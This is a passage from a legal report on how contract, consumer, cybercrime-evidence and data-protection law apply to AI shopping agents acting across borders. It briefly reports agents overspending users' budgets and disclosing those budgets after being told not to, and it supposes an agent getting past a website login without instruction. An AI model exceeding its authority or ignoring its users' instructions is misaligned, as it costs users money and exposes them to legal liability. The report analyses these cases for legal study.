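The UN followed with a treaty on electronic contracts in 2005. Article 12 protects a contract from challenge on the sole ground that no human reviewed what an automated system did. Article 14 lets a person who mistypes an order to such a system withdraw the mistake if the system gave no chance to correct it, but it does not cover an agent's mistakes. Under the treaty, a party does not have a place of business somewhere merely because its computers are there, so the Irish data centre would not be enough to establish one. The treaty is of limited help to the Toronto user because it excludes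 purchases for personal use. None of the seven countries named in the lens example had joined it by September 2026, according to the status table of UNCITRAL (2026), the UN commission on trade law.

### Whose knowledge counts

The statutes made software contracts valid but left unclear how to apply rules that depend on what a party knew or believed. The leading case on that question arose from cryptocurrency trading.

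Quoine ran a trading platform in Singapore, and a company called B2C2 traded on it with its own software. In April 2017 a fault cut the platform off from outside price data, so B2C2's program used a price that its programmer had set in advance, 10 bitcoin for one unit of another currency, ether. The platform's software classified some other customers as no longer having enough collateral for their loans and sold their bitcoin at the best price available, which was B2C2's. B2C2 received millions of dollars' worth of bitcoin for its ether, at about 250 times the market rate, according to Gilbert + Tobin, an Australian law firm. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

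Quoine's main defence was that the contracts were void for mistake. Under Singapore law, as under English law, a contract is void if one side was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other side knew it. No human at B2C2 knew about the trades when they happened. In 2020 the Court of Appeal held, by four judges to one, that what mattered was the programmer's knowledge from the time he wrote the program until the trades took place. He had chosen the fallback price to protect B2C2 when data ran out, and the evidence did not show that he expected only a mistaken trader to accept it, so Quoine lost on the contract claim. The dissenting judge, Jonathan Mance, would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on seeing the trades, and considered the mistake obvious.

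The majority's approach suits a program that does only what its programmer specified. The trial judge had stressed that both sides' programs were of this kind, and left open what should happen with software that could be said to have a mind of its own. For the lens purchase, it is unclear whose knowledge a court would examine, because the user typed one sentence and the provider's engineers in California never thought about lenses. A shop that listed a lens at a hundredth of its proper price might find that no human had the knowledge it needed to prove.

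*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) gets more attention than *Quoine* but decides less. After a death in the family, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot told him he could claim the reduction within 90 days of buying a ticket, which contradicted the airline's policy. Before a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, Air Canada argued, as the tribunal understood it, that the chatbot was legally distinct from the airline and responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this, treated the chatbot as part of the website, and awarded about C$650 in damages. Because the award was for careless misinformation, the case does not establish that a chatbot can commit a company to a contract, and the tribunal's decisions do not bind other courts. The case mainly shows that an adjudicator is likely to reject a business's attempt to blame its own software.

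### The UNCITRAL model law

UNCITRAL returned to the subject because AI made it harder to trace a system's output to anyone's will. It adopted the Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024 and published the text with a guide for legislators (UNCITRAL, 2025). The model law expressly covers systems whose output nobody can predict exactly from the input, including the language models in today's agents. It has no force until a legislature enacts it.

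Article 5 repeats the older rule that a contract is not invalid solely because no human reviewed the system's actions. The contract can still be invalid on other grounds, such as the sale breaching a consumer statute.

Article 7 covers attribution, the legal step of treating a machine's act as the act of a person or company. If the parties have agreed on a procedure, for example by joining a platform with its own rules, that procedure applies. Otherwise the act is attributed to "the person who uses the system for that purpose". UNCITRAL explains in the guide that this means whoever has the strongest link to the act, judged objectively. Relevant factors include who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. The person need not have known about the individual steps, and an unexpected result alone does not prevent attribution.

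For the lenses, these factors conflict, because the user started the agent and receives the goods, while the provider controls most of how the agent works. The user is still more likely to be the contracting party. The guide allows for people contracting through systems that third parties operate, and does not make those operators parties to the contract. The user keeps any claim against the provider for a badly designed agent.

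Article 8, on unexpected actions, is optional because some delegates thought a special rule unnecessary and feared that it would disturb national contract law. It stops the other party from relying on an agent's act if the agent's user could not reasonably have expected the act and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it. Gilbert + Tobin give the example, which predates the text, of an American who persuaded a car dealer's chatbot to sell him a new car for a dollar. He could hardly have believed that the dealer meant it. UNCITRAL also considered a rule on how to establish a user's state of mind, the problem in *Quoine*, but dropped it.

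It is unclear whether any state has enacted the model law. UNCITRAL's overview of 1 September 2026 shows which states have enacted its older model laws but has no column for this one. Slaw describes a new Commonwealth model law meant to help Commonwealth members, including Canada, adopt the newer UN texts. For now, courts have to work with national contract law and the statutes from around 2000.

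The European Law Institute, an association of lawyers that drafts proposals for European legislation, has also proposed model rules for digital assistants that make contracts for consumers. According to HCCH's *Private International Law Aspects of the Digital Economy* (2024), one principle sets out when an assistant's actions count as the user's, and another keeps all consumer legislation in force for contracts that an assistant negotiates or concludes. The second may help buyers more than any theory of attribution, because they keep any right to cancel when they buy through software.

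*ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) contains draft clauses that companies could put into their contracts with each other. The European Law Institute had not approved the draft of 28 May. In July UNCITRAL told its secretariat to cooperate with the Institute on such terms, according to ICLRC's *Notes from UNCITRAL* (2026), a report by observers from a Russian research centre. Standard terms could spread faster than legislation, but they are less useful to a shop and a customer who have never dealt with each other and have no framework agreement to put them in.

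### Which country's contract law

None of these texts determines whether Japanese or Canadian law applies. HCCH's *Private International Law Aspects of the Digital Economy* (2026) notes that the UNCITRAL model law leaves open how to locate the parties to an automated contract when they have not chosen a law.

EU courts use the Rome I Regulation to decide which country's law governs a contract. The parties may choose the law of any country, usually through a clause in the seller's terms. If they choose none, the law of the seller's home country normally governs a sale of goods. Japan's statute leads to much the same result between businesses. If a camera dealer in Toronto used an agent to buy from the Japanese shop, the UN sales convention of 1980 would also apply, because Canada and Japan have both joined it. The convention replaces national law on matters such as delivery and defects unless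 the parties exclude it.

For consumer contracts, article 6 of Rome I instead applies the law of the consumer's home country if the trader does business there or directs its activities there (the targeting test). The parties can choose another law, but the consumer keeps the protections that their home law makes compulsory. If the targeting test is not met, the ordinary rules apply and the seller's law governs.

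Japan protects consumers without a targeting test. Even if the parties chose Japanese law in the contract, a foreign consumer can invoke the compulsory protections of their home law in a Japanese court. There are exceptions, including when the trader did not know, and had good reason not to know, where the consumer lived or that the buyer was a consumer.

An agent can easily give a shop good reason not to know where the buyer lives. Suppose an agent orders lenses for a user in Canada. The order arrives from an Irish internet address, in fluent Japanese, for delivery to a forwarding company in Osaka. The billing details may show that the user lives in Canada, but a shop that uses an outside payment service may never see them. If the order form asks for the buyer's country and the agent picks Japan because it is the only option, a court that treats the agent's acts as the user's would presumably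 hold the false answer against the user.

Sellers can find it just as hard to tell whether the buyer is a consumer. In a 2005 case about jurisdiction, the EU's highest court held that people who give the impression of buying for a business cannot then claim a consumer's protection. An agent that orders eight lenses through a corporate account might well give that impression. Similarly, the UN sales convention excludes goods bought for personal use only if the seller knew or ought to have known about that use. Sellers could solve much of this problem by asking for the buyer's home country and purpose in a format that agents can read, and signed purchase mandates could include the answers.

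### Does an agent's click accept the clause?

Suppose the shop's terms specify Japanese law, and the agent ticks the box to accept them. The statutes favour the shop. Section 14 of the American Act upholds a contract even if nobody reviewed its terms, and article 7 of the model law would attribute the click to the user. Courts generally hold human buyers to the terms they accept, though buyers rarely read them, so it would be odd if a buyer could escape a clause by having software tick the box.

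American courts have enforced website terms against companies whose software, rather than staff, visited the site. In *Cairo v. Crossmedia* (2005), a federal court in California upheld a clause specifying where disputes had to be heard. Cairo's software had repeatedly collected information from Crossmedia's sites, and the court held that this repeated use was enough to impute knowledge of the terms to Cairo. The lens purchase is quite different because the Toronto user has never heard of the shop and the agent went there only once, while Cairo was a business that chose its targets and kept returning to them.

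European law gives the buyer more scope to dispute consent to the clause. Under article 10 of Rome I, the law named in the clause normally decides whether the buyer accepted it, which is circular but workable. However, a buyer can rely on the law of their own country to show that they did not consent, if it would be unreasonable to judge their conduct by the chosen law. This exception was written for cases of silence, such as a failure to answer a letter. A buyer who gave an agent no instruction about foreign shops has a credible argument under it, but might still lose because they did send the agent to buy.

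In consumer cases, the wording of the clause may matter more than the click. The EU's highest court held in 2016, in a case against Amazon, that a choice-of-law term is unfair if it misleads consumers into thinking that only the chosen law applies. A clause that says only that Japanese law governs would probably be unfair under that test if the shop had directed its sales to the EU. Ontario's consumer statute applies despite any agreement to the contrary, so an Ontario court would be unlikely to let the clause override it.

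### Lenses at 20 per cent over budget

Suppose the user set a limit of 100,000 yen and the agent paid 120,000. Gilbert + Tobin report on an experiment in which agents overspent in this way. When shopping online for a mobile phone, the agents paid substantially more than the user's maximum in 10 per cent of cases, and in nearly 20 per cent when the budget was mid-range. Some paid more than the retail price even though they had information about it.

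Under Japanese law the user most likely has to pay. Japan has no general cooling-off period for online orders. Buyers have a default right to return goods within eight days, but a shop can override it by displaying its own policy, and it does not cover buyers outside Japan. The user could try to rescind the order for mistake, which the Civil Code allows when a declaration differs from what the person intended and the difference is important enough. But someone whose mistake came from gross negligence normally cannot rescind unless the other side knew of the mistake, should obviously have noticed it, or shared it. A court might consider it grossly negligent to hand over a payment card with no hard limit, and the shop did not know that a budget existed. Japanese law makes it easier for consumers to rescind an order after clicking the wrong thing if the site has no confirmation page, but most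 shops have one, and here the agent confirmed the order.

The result is the opposite under German law. If the user lives in Munich and the shop advertises delivery to Germany, article 6 of Rome I preserves German consumer protection despite the Japanese-law clause. EU rules give online buyers 14 days after delivery to withdraw for any reason, so the user can return the lenses for a full refund of 120,000 yen, regardless of the budget or the agent's conduct. If the shop failed to tell the buyer about this right, as a shop in Japan easily might, the period is extended by 12 months.

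Ontario, where the user lives, falls between the two. Its 2002 statute gives buyers no general right to change their minds about an online purchase. The buyer can cancel if the shop left out information that the statute requires before the sale, or never sent a proper copy of the agreement. The shop did not know about these requirements.

Article 8 of the model law would probably not help the user even if Japan had enacted it. The shop neither knew nor had reason to know that 120,000 yen was too much, and the user probably could reasonably have expected the overspending, given how often agents do it. The user would have a stronger case if the agent told the shop its limit while haggling and then accepted a higher price, because the shop would then know that the agent was exceeding its instructions. This is quite possible, since the agents in the phone experiment routinely revealed their users'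 budgets after being told not to. The user would still have to show that they could not reasonably have expected the overspending.

If the contract remains binding, whether the user or the California provider bears the extra 20,000 yen depends mainly on the terms the user accepted when signing up.

### Tool or agent

Lawyers disagree about why the user should be bound. UNCITRAL treats automated systems as tools with no will of their own. Others would apply the law of agency by analogy, treating the software much like a human buyer whom the user had given a budget.

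The best argument for the tool approach is that it places the loss on the user, who is better able to prevent it. The user can choose a reliable agent and put a spending cap on the card, while the shop cannot see the user's instructions. The approach also lets shops accept orders without investigating, and judges do not have to decide what a program intended. Oliver, one of the writers whom Gilbert + Tobin discuss, reaches a similar result by arguing that anyone who sets up an AI program to make contracts is openly offering to deal on whatever terms the program proposes. But few users mean to offer that much, and the legal scholar Lauren Scholz objects that vague instructions cannot supply the intention that a contractual promise requires.

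Agency law has a better account of delegation because it was developed for principals who let somebody else use judgement, and it limits what the delegate can commit them to. A principal is bound by what they authorised (actual authority), and by what their own words or conduct reasonably led the other side to believe they had authorised (apparent authority). Baker McKenzie suggest that for software this would mean looking at the permissions, credentials and instructions the agent received, and at how its authority appeared to the other side. The usual objection is that an agent has to be a legal person. Scholz answers that courts could treat programs as "constructive agents" for contracts without making them persons. It is harder to answer the practical objection that software has no money to pay damages. When a human agent exceeds their authority and the principal is not bound, the other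 side can sue the agent instead.

The choice of theory rarely changes the result for the overspending. The budget limited the agent's actual authority to 100,000 yen. But by giving the agent a working card, the user arguably gave it apparent authority to spend what the card allowed, and the shop can rely on that unless it knew the limit. The result under Article 8 depends on much the same question of what the shop knew.

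The tool theory and the agency theory can give different results when a case depends on what the buyer knew. Suppose a shop accidentally lists a 120,000-yen lens at 1,200 yen, and the buyer's software agent notes in its log that the price looks like an error before it buys. If the agent is only a tool, the shop has to find a human who knew, and may fail. Agency law generally attributes an agent's knowledge to its principal, so the shop could use the log to show that the buyer's side knew of the mistake. That result seems fairer, and it keeps people from profiting from others' errors by deliberately not watching their own software. The tool theory works well for deciding who is party to the contract, but courts have good reason to borrow from agency law on questions of knowledge.

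Applying agency law to software complicates cross-border cases. Rome I covers whether the parties consented to a contract, but expressly excludes the question whether an agent can bind a principal to a third party. A European court that treated the software as an agent would have to apply its own national rules to that question. Under Germany's rules, for example, the applicable law depends in some situations on where the agent is based and in others on where it uses its authority. Neither place is easy to identify when a program running in Ireland uses a Canadian's card on a Japanese website.

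## 2000–2026: Investigating cybercrime across borders

Getting past the login on the Australian site may be a crime, which the police would investigate. They have to identify the hacker, obtain evidence that a court will accept and take a suspect into custody, and they normally can't do any of this on another state's territory without permission. States have had little trouble claiming jurisdiction over foreign hackers. Obtaining evidence has been harder, because a company abroad often holds the records that identify the hacker, and much of the law made since 2000 concerns how to get those records.

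### Ivanov and Gorshkov

In 2000 the FBI was looking for people who broke into American internet providers, banks and online shops, stole card numbers and demanded money to keep quiet. Dozens of businesses in ten states were victims, according to The Seattle Times' *E-sting nets 2 Russian hackers; FBI alleges pair stole credit info* (2001). The investigation led to Alexey Ivanov and Vasiliy Gorshkov, two young men in Chelyabinsk. Russia does not extradite its citizens, so the FBI set up a fake security company called Invita in Seattle and invited the two men to a meeting. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Western District of Washington, agents posing as Invita's staff first had them break into a test network to prove their skills. At the meeting, in November 2000, Gorshkov said that the FBI could not get them in Russia. When someone asked about credit cards, he said that "this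 kind of question is better discussed in Russia". The agents then arrested both men.

The agents had recorded the men's keystrokes on Invita's computers. A few days later, the agents used a captured password to reach two computers in Russia over the internet, copied the contents, and obtained an American warrant before examining the copy. They found more than 50,000 card numbers and learned that the men had automated much of the fraud. The men's programs opened thousands of anonymous email accounts, linked them to PayPal accounts that used stolen cards, and manipulated eBay auctions so that the men were both seller and winning bidder.

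Gorshkov asked the court to exclude this evidence, and in May 2001 the judge refused. He held that the constitutional limit on searches did not protect a foreigner's property outside the United States, and that Russian law did not apply to the agents. In Connecticut, where Ivanov faced charges, a judge applied the effects test and held that American computer-crime law covered what Ivanov had done from Russia, because he had intended and caused harm in the United States. Gorshkov received three years in prison and an order to repay nearly $700,000, and Ivanov received four years.

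Russia objected to the copying, and in 2002 its security service, the FSB, opened a criminal case against one of the FBI agents, Michael Schuler, for unauthorised access to computers in Russia. Nothing came of the case, and the FBI gave Schuler and a colleague its director's award for the investigation. Russia had a respectable argument under the *Lotus* judgment, but the agents never left Seattle, and states still disagree about whether copying data remotely counts as acting abroad.

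The operation was also hard to repeat. An American official conceded that "it's not a technique we'll be able to use very often", The Moscow Times reported. Russian hackers were soon warning each other online.

### The Budapest Convention

In May 2000 a young man in Manila released the "Love Bug", a worm that spread by email to millions of computers around the world. Investigators found him within days, but prosecutors had to drop the case because releasing a worm was not yet a crime under Philippine law. A gap like that also protects an offender from foreign prosecutors, because states commonly extradite a suspect, or search a home for another state, only if the conduct is also a crime under their own law. This condition is called dual criminality.

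The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a treaty for signature in Budapest in November 2001 to close such gaps. It had 82 parties by May 2026, according to CADE's *Papua New Guinea joins Budapest Convention on cybercrime* (2026). By 2025, all seven countries in the lens example had joined except Ireland, which signed in 2002 but had not ratified.

The Council of Europe's *Convention on Cybercrime* (2025), a booklet with the treaty's text, lists the acts that each party must make criminal. They include entering a computer system "without right", intercepting private transmissions, damaging data, seriously hindering a system, and making or selling tools for these purposes. Parties must also punish computer forgery and fraud, offences involving child sexual abuse material, and commercial copyright infringement. Every offence requires intent. For illegal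 access, a state may also require that the offender bypassed a security measure or meant to obtain data. A company is liable if one of its leaders commits an offence for its benefit, or if poor supervision allowed someone under its authority to do so. These rules presuppose a human offender, so they are hard to apply when an AI agent bypasses a login without being told to.

Under article 22, a party must be able to prosecute offences committed on its territory, on its ships and aircraft, and by its nationals abroad if the act is also a crime where they committed it. States may opt out of all of these except the rule on territory. The treaty's explanatory report treats an attack as committed on a state's territory if the target computer is there, even if the attacker is not. Australia could therefore prosecute over the login without having to show that anyone targeted Australia. Canada may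 well be able to prosecute too, since the user gave the instruction in Toronto. The treaty tells states with competing claims to consult, "where appropriate", about who should prosecute, but it does not rank their claims. If a state refuses to extradite someone solely because of their nationality, it must put the case to its own prosecutors when the other state asks.

Article 32 is the treaty's one exception to the rule that police must ask another country before obtaining data stored there. Police may look at publicly available data anywhere. They may also obtain data stored in another party's territory if they have the "lawful and voluntary consent" of a person entitled to disclose it. Eurojust (2024), the EU's agency for cooperation between prosecutors, calls this the treaty's most important provision on access across borders, but it covers little. It would not have covered the FBI's copying,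 because neither man consented and Russia has never joined the treaty, partly because it objects to this article. For the Australian login, police in Sydney could ask the Toronto user to download the agent's history and send it to them. They probably couldn't rely on the California company's consent, because the treaty's committee has advised that a provider generally holds its users' data without having the right to disclose it.

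### Asking the other state

If no one consents, the normal route is mutual legal assistance, in which one state formally asks another to gather evidence for a criminal case. If Australian police want the agent's logs, they draft a request that meets American legal standards, and Australia's central authority checks it and sends it to the Justice Department in Washington. Lawyers there review the request, often send it back for more detail, and pass it to a federal prosecutor, who asks a judge for a warrant. The company then produces the data, which returns to Australia by the same route.

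The Council of Europe's *T-CY assessment report* (2014) collected replies from 42 states on how formal requests for evidence from abroad worked in practice. States considered the procedure so complex and slow that they often did not use it, and they often abandoned investigations. Responses to requests took between 6 and 24 months, according to a summary of the findings by the law firm Nyman Gibson Miralis. Police contacted each other informally between 10 and 50 times as often as they made formal requests, although in most cases they could not use the resulting information as evidence in court. Figures from the few states with statistics also showed that evidence was unevenly distributed between countries. Australia sent 97 requests for data in 2011–12 and received 10, while Turkey sent 364 in 2012 and received 11. The United States sent and received hundreds.

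The Budapest Convention helps keep evidence from disappearing while a state prepares a full request for it. Each party runs a 24-hour contact point and can ask another party to have data preserved for at least 60 days. The state that receives a preservation request may not insist on dual criminality, except in limited cases outside the treaty's own list of crimes.

Much of the delay comes from checks that protect people. A judge in the country where the company is located can ask whether the request is justified, and a state can refuse to help with a political prosecution. Every faster route since then has either replaced these checks with others or gone without them.

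### Microsoft's server in Dublin

In December 2013, American investigators in a drug case obtained a warrant for the contents of a Microsoft email account. Microsoft had stored the messages in Dublin because it placed accounts near the country users named when they signed up. The company handed over the account data it kept in the United States but refused to retrieve the messages. It argued that an American warrant does not reach Ireland and that the government should ask the Irish authorities. The government replied that Microsoft could retrieve the messages from Washington State, so no search would take place abroad.

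A federal appeals court agreed with Microsoft in 2016. Under the ruling, users could put their messages beyond the reach of an American warrant by misstating their country. Some companies also moved data between countries automatically, so whether a warrant applied could change when the data moved. The Supreme Court heard the case in February 2018, but in March Congress passed the CLOUD Act, which resolved the issue in the government's favor, and the Court dismissed the case as moot.

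Under the CLOUD Act, a provider subject to American jurisdiction must produce data that it controls, wherever the data is stored. Ordinary American safeguards still apply, so investigators need a judge's warrant for the contents of messages. The provider can ask the court to cancel an order if the customer is a foreigner living abroad and compliance could break the law of a country that has an agreement with the United States. For the lens agent, the location of the servers in Ireland would hardly matter to American police, because they would serve the company in California.

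The Act also lets foreign states order data directly from American companies, but only under an agreement with Washington. The Balsillie Papers' *Whose Law Governs Canadian Data?* (2026) describes such an agreement as a standing authorisation that replaces the separate request and American court order in each case. The foreign state's laws must meet American standards on privacy and civil liberties, and a judge or other independent authority there must be able to review the orders. Orders must concern serious crime and may not target Americans or anyone in the United States. The agreements with Britain (in force since October 2022) and Australia (since January 2024) set no general deadline, but they eliminate the months that requests would otherwise spend in ministries and courts. The United States has been negotiating with Canada and the EU.

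Britain has used its agreement mostly for wiretaps and rarely to collect stored evidence. By October 2024 it had sent American companies 20,142 requests, of which only 37 were orders for stored data, according to Justice Department figures reported by Lawfare.

Critics objected from the start that no American judge would see these orders. A lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union wrote in 2018 that the Act failed to protect human rights and gave the attorney general far too much power, as Reason recalled. Supporters answered that without such a law, foreign governments would force companies to store data locally, where no American standard would apply. In early 2025, news broke that Britain had secretly ordered Apple to provide access to encrypted backups. Britain issued the order under its own surveillance law, not under the agreement. But only months earlier, the Justice Department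 had certified to Congress that British law had "robust" privacy protections, and two members of Congress asked it to reconsider, according to Stars and Stripes (2025). In August 2025, American officials said that Britain had dropped the demand. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil-liberties group, still wanted Congress to change the Act so that other countries could not issue similar orders, Defense One (2025) reported. By October, British media had reported a new order, limited to users in Britain.

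Foreign governments have the opposite complaint, that American police can access data stored in their countries. In November 2026, Secretary of State Marco Rubio told American diplomats to push back against that complaint, according to EUalive's *Rubio tells diplomats to defend U.S. data access law* (2026).

### Direct orders in Europe

The parties to the Budapest Convention adopted their own shortcut in 2021. The Second Additional Protocol allows police in one state to order a company in another to reveal who holds an account, and to ask a registrar who owns a domain name. If the company does not answer within 30 days, the police can ask its government to enforce the order. Requests for traffic data, such as connection records, still go through the other government, but with deadlines of weeks rather than no fixed limit. A state may insist on receiving notice of orders to its companies,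 and the protocol has detailed rules on personal data. Obtaining the contents of messages still requires mutual legal assistance, except that emergencies are handled faster.

The protocol is not in force because it needs five ratifications. The Council of Europe's *Second Additional Protocol to the Cybercrime Convention* page lists 52 signatories and four ratifications, the latest by Costa Rica in April 2026.

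The EU's version is stronger and in use. Since 18 August 2026, a court or prosecutor in one member state has been able to order data directly from a provider's office or representative in another. As *The EU's E-Evidence Legal Framework* (Salgado, Propp and Giacometti, 2026) explains, the provider has 10 days to produce the data, or 8 hours if someone's life or safety is in danger. The authority can also order the provider to preserve data for 60 days, and can extend that by 30. European requests through mutual legal assistance had taken about 10 months on average, according to ComplexDiscovery, a trade publication on digital evidence.

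A prosecutor can order a provider to hand over data that identifies a user. An order for traffic data or the contents of messages needs a judge's approval, and the crime must either carry a maximum sentence of at least three years in prison or be a listed offence, such as one against computer systems. In many of these cases, the authorities in the provider's state receive notice and have 10 days to object, for example because the order would manifestly breach fundamental rights. In an emergency, the provider hands over the data first, and those authorities then have 96 hours to object to its use. The person whose data was sought can challenge the order in a court of the state that issued it, although that state may delay telling them about it.

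Like the Digital Services Act, the rules cover American and other foreign companies with a substantial connection to the EU. These companies must appoint a local representative. If a provider ignores an order, it and its representative are both liable for penalties of up to 2 per cent of the provider's worldwide turnover, whereas Ofcom has no local representative of 4chan to penalise.

The main objection is that companies now do some of the work of foreign judges. Salgado and colleagues explain that a provider normally sees only a standard certificate, not the order itself, so it may be unable to spot an abusive order. The reply is that a judge has already approved the sensitive orders and that a second state can refuse them. This is a fair answer for orders seeking message contents, but a weaker one for orders that only identify a user, because the provider's state is not notified of those.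 Being identified may be the main danger for a government critic who posts anonymously.

The system started unevenly, with only 11 of the 27 member states having passed the laws needed for representatives by 24 July 2026, according to a law firm's count cited by HaystackID (2026). In September, French magistrates still could not use the orders because France had no such law, Loupia (2026) reported in *Les magistrats français réclament l'outil européen qui doit accélérer leurs enquêtes numériques*. Morrison Foerster told companies the same month, in *A MoFo Privacy Minute Q&A* (2026), that other authorities had begun sending orders. Most of the work will fall on Ireland, whose justice minister expects more than 600 providers to name an addressee there and to receive hundreds of thousands of orders a year.

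An American statute generally forbids American companies to give the contents of messages to a foreign government unless an agreement allows it, and the EU does not yet have one. A provider in that position can object, and a European court then weighs the interests of both sides.

### The UN convention

Russia had long wanted a treaty to rival the Budapest Convention, and proposed one that would have covered "extremism", "subversion" and "discrediting the authorities", as Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism’* (2026) recounts. In December 2024, the UN adopted a narrower treaty that deals mainly with hacking, fraud and sexual abuse, and opened it for signature in Hanoi in October 2025.

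The UN Convention against Cybercrime largely follows the Budapest model. One state asks another for evidence, and the other state orders it from companies on its territory. The convention provides a network of contact points for urgent requests, but it sets no fixed deadline for answers and has no counterpart to article 32 of the Budapest Convention. It differs mainly in its potential membership, which includes countries such as Russia and China that have not joined the Budapest Convention.

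Human-rights groups object mainly to the breadth of the cooperation. States can request electronic evidence for any crime punishable by at least four years in prison, which in some countries includes same-sex relations or criticising the government. Governments that support the treaty reply that it cannot be interpreted as permitting the suppression of human rights, and that a state can refuse a request, including when the act is not a crime under its own law. These safeguards should work when a democracy receives the request, but they give much less protection to a dissident whose data is held in a country sympathetic to the requesting government.

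The treaty will not matter to investigators for some time. According to *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse* (Propp, 2026), it had 96 signatories on 4 December 2026, including Australia, Canada and Britain but not the United States. Three had ratified it, and it needs 40 ratifications to take effect. Governments have not agreed on how far outside groups may take part in the treaty's meetings, according to *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026). But they will meet in January 2027 to consider negotiating an additional protocol, which Propp fears will give Russia another chance to promote its ideas on controlling information.

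### How often cases succeed

No government seems to publish a success rate for cross-border cases. The Council of Europe says only that "a very small share" of reported cybercrime leads to a prosecution or court decision. Third Way, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2018 that about three in a thousand incidents reported to the FBI's complaint centre led to an arrest or other enforcement action. The estimate is rough because nobody matches complaints to cases, and one arrested person can have thousands of victims. It also includes crimes that never crossed a border, which are presumably easier to solve.

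Stopping a fraudulent transfer is easier than catching the person behind it, but only in the first days. In 2023 the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received reports of $12.5 billion in losses. Its recovery team tried to stop transfers worth $758 million and froze $538 million, which was 71 per cent of the amount it attempted to stop and about 4 per cent of reported losses. Most of the frozen money had gone to American banks. Cryptocurrency is harder to recover, but it can be done. After Colonial Pipeline paid a ransom of 75 bitcoin in May 2021, the FBI recovered about 64 of them within a month because it had obtained the key to the wallet.

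A suspect's location matters more than the strength of the evidence. In March 2017 the United States charged four men over a break-in at Yahoo that exposed 500 million accounts. One of them, Karim Baratov, lived in Ontario. Canadian police arrested him that month, he gave up his right to fight extradition, and an American judge sentenced him to five years. The other three, including two FSB officers, were in Russia and have never faced an American court.

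The case of Vladislav Klyushin, a Moscow businessman, shows the same split. He and others traded on unpublished company results that hackers had stolen from two American firms that file such documents. Swiss police arrested him in 2021 when he flew in for a ski holiday, and a Boston jury convicted him two years later. Ivan Ermakov, the co-defendant who prosecutors said did the hacking, never appeared for trial. Prosecutors still proved the intrusion, largely with data from servers in the United States and a few other countries, as emptywheel (2023) describes. Neither firm had noticed the intrusion until an American agency told them. Klyushin went home in a prisoner exchange in 2024.

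Police can sometimes seize suspects' equipment and funds even when they can't arrest the suspects. In 2024, the U.S. Department of Justice announced that American and Dutch authorities had shut down Cryptex, an exchange that served criminals, and recovered millions of dollars in cryptocurrency. The department charged two Russians the same day, though neither was in custody. Such operations can be worthwhile even if nobody goes to prison, though criminals often rebuild elsewhere.

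Working relationships also matter, and no treaty has made up for a government that does not want to help. The Council of Europe argues that the Budapest Convention is useful in practice mainly because it brings together hundreds of investigators who then help each other beyond what the treaty requires. The organisation has an interest in believing this, but its own survey found a strong preference for informal contact, which fits the claim.

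### The traces an agent leaves

By these standards, extradition in the Australian login case would be legally straightforward. The user is in Canada, which extradites its own citizens, and the company is in the United States. Australia's maximum penalty for simply accessing restricted data is two years in prison, which meets the Budapest Convention's one-year threshold for extradition. Still, Australia would be very unlikely to request a person's extradition over the price of a lens.

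Police would have more difficulty with the first step, finding out who was behind the visit. The site's records show a connection from a data centre in Ireland. The host can identify the company that rents the machines, but only the provider's logs connect the visit to an account in Toronto. Those logs may also contain the user's instruction, each page the agent opened and each tool it used, and possibly its reasoning when it reached the login. Police investigating a human burglar almost never get a record like this. They could learn from it that the user asked for the break-in, or that the user knew nothing about it.

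Australia's agreement with the United States covers only crimes with a maximum sentence of at least three years. A bare login offence has a two-year maximum, so the police would have to return to mutual legal assistance. Some providers delete logs after 30 days, and some keep none for certain business customers. The police would have to act quickly to have any logs preserved, because a request that takes six months would otherwise arrive after they had been deleted.

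German police investigating one of the 400 messages could in principle use the EU's orders and get an answer in 10 days, but those rules may not cover agents. They apply to services through which users communicate with each other, and to services that store or process data for users if storage is a defining part of the service. An email provider plainly qualifies, but a shopping agent that keeps a history as a by-product may not, and its provider has reason to contest this. Police would also have to decide what kind of data to request. Microsoft requires a warrant for the contents of a customer's data but only a subpoena for the rest. An agent's log mixes the two, because a list of the sites it visited can reveal what the user asked for.

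The logs are concentrated in a few places. Most agents rely on American models, and many technology companies run their European business from Ireland. American authorities can therefore obtain most of the logs with a domestic warrant, and European authorities can increasingly obtain them by sending orders to company offices in Dublin. Brazil has no CLOUD Act agreement and cannot use the EU's orders, so its police would have to send a request to the US government and wait for a response.

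None of these routes leads to a log if the user runs the agent without a provider. Anyone with a suitable computer can download an open model, connect it to a browser and have it shop online, and no provider will have an account or history to hand over. But an agent running on a home computer in Toronto would connect from a Canadian address that the internet company could match to a household, which is more than the Irish address reveals. A careful user would route the traffic through other countries, as hackers have long done, and police would then have to piece the case together from the records of server hosts, payment companies and victims, as they did with Klyushin.

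The record of what the user told the agent to do is much harder to replace. If the agent is hosted, that record is kept by a company with no stake in whether the user is guilty. The record for a self-hosted agent exists only on the user's machine, if the user kept it, and Australian police would need Canadian police to seize the computer before anyone wiped it.

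## 2017–2026: Scraping foreign websites

The Toronto user's agent copied listings from websites in twelve countries before it wrote to anyone or bought anything. People who object to such scraping have mostly relied on data-protection law, which gives rights to the people a page describes; computer-access law, which protects the machine that serves the page; and contract law, which enforces the site owner's terms. The same copying may violate one of these and not the others, and some apply more widely abroad than others.

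### How far the GDPR reaches

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018. It covers almost any handling of information about an identifiable person, including copying a name from a public page. The controller, whoever decides why and how to process the data, has most of the duties. A processor, such as a hosting company, handles data on a controller's behalf and has fewer.

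Under article 3, the regulation applies to a controller or processor in three main situations:

- it has an establishment in the EU and processes the data in the context of that establishment's activities, wherever the processing happens and wherever the people live;
- it has no establishment in the EU, but the processing is related to offering goods or services to people there, paid or free;
- it has no establishment in the EU, but the processing is related to monitoring what people do there.

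The rule on offering goods or services is a targeting test. The rule on monitoring is closer to an effects test, because it can apply even if the company does not want European customers. However, the European Data Protection Board, through which the national authorities agree on guidance, does not treat all online collection as monitoring. It considers the company's purpose, and especially whether the company then analyses or profiles people's behaviour. Britain kept the same rules when it left the EU, with the UK in place of the Union.

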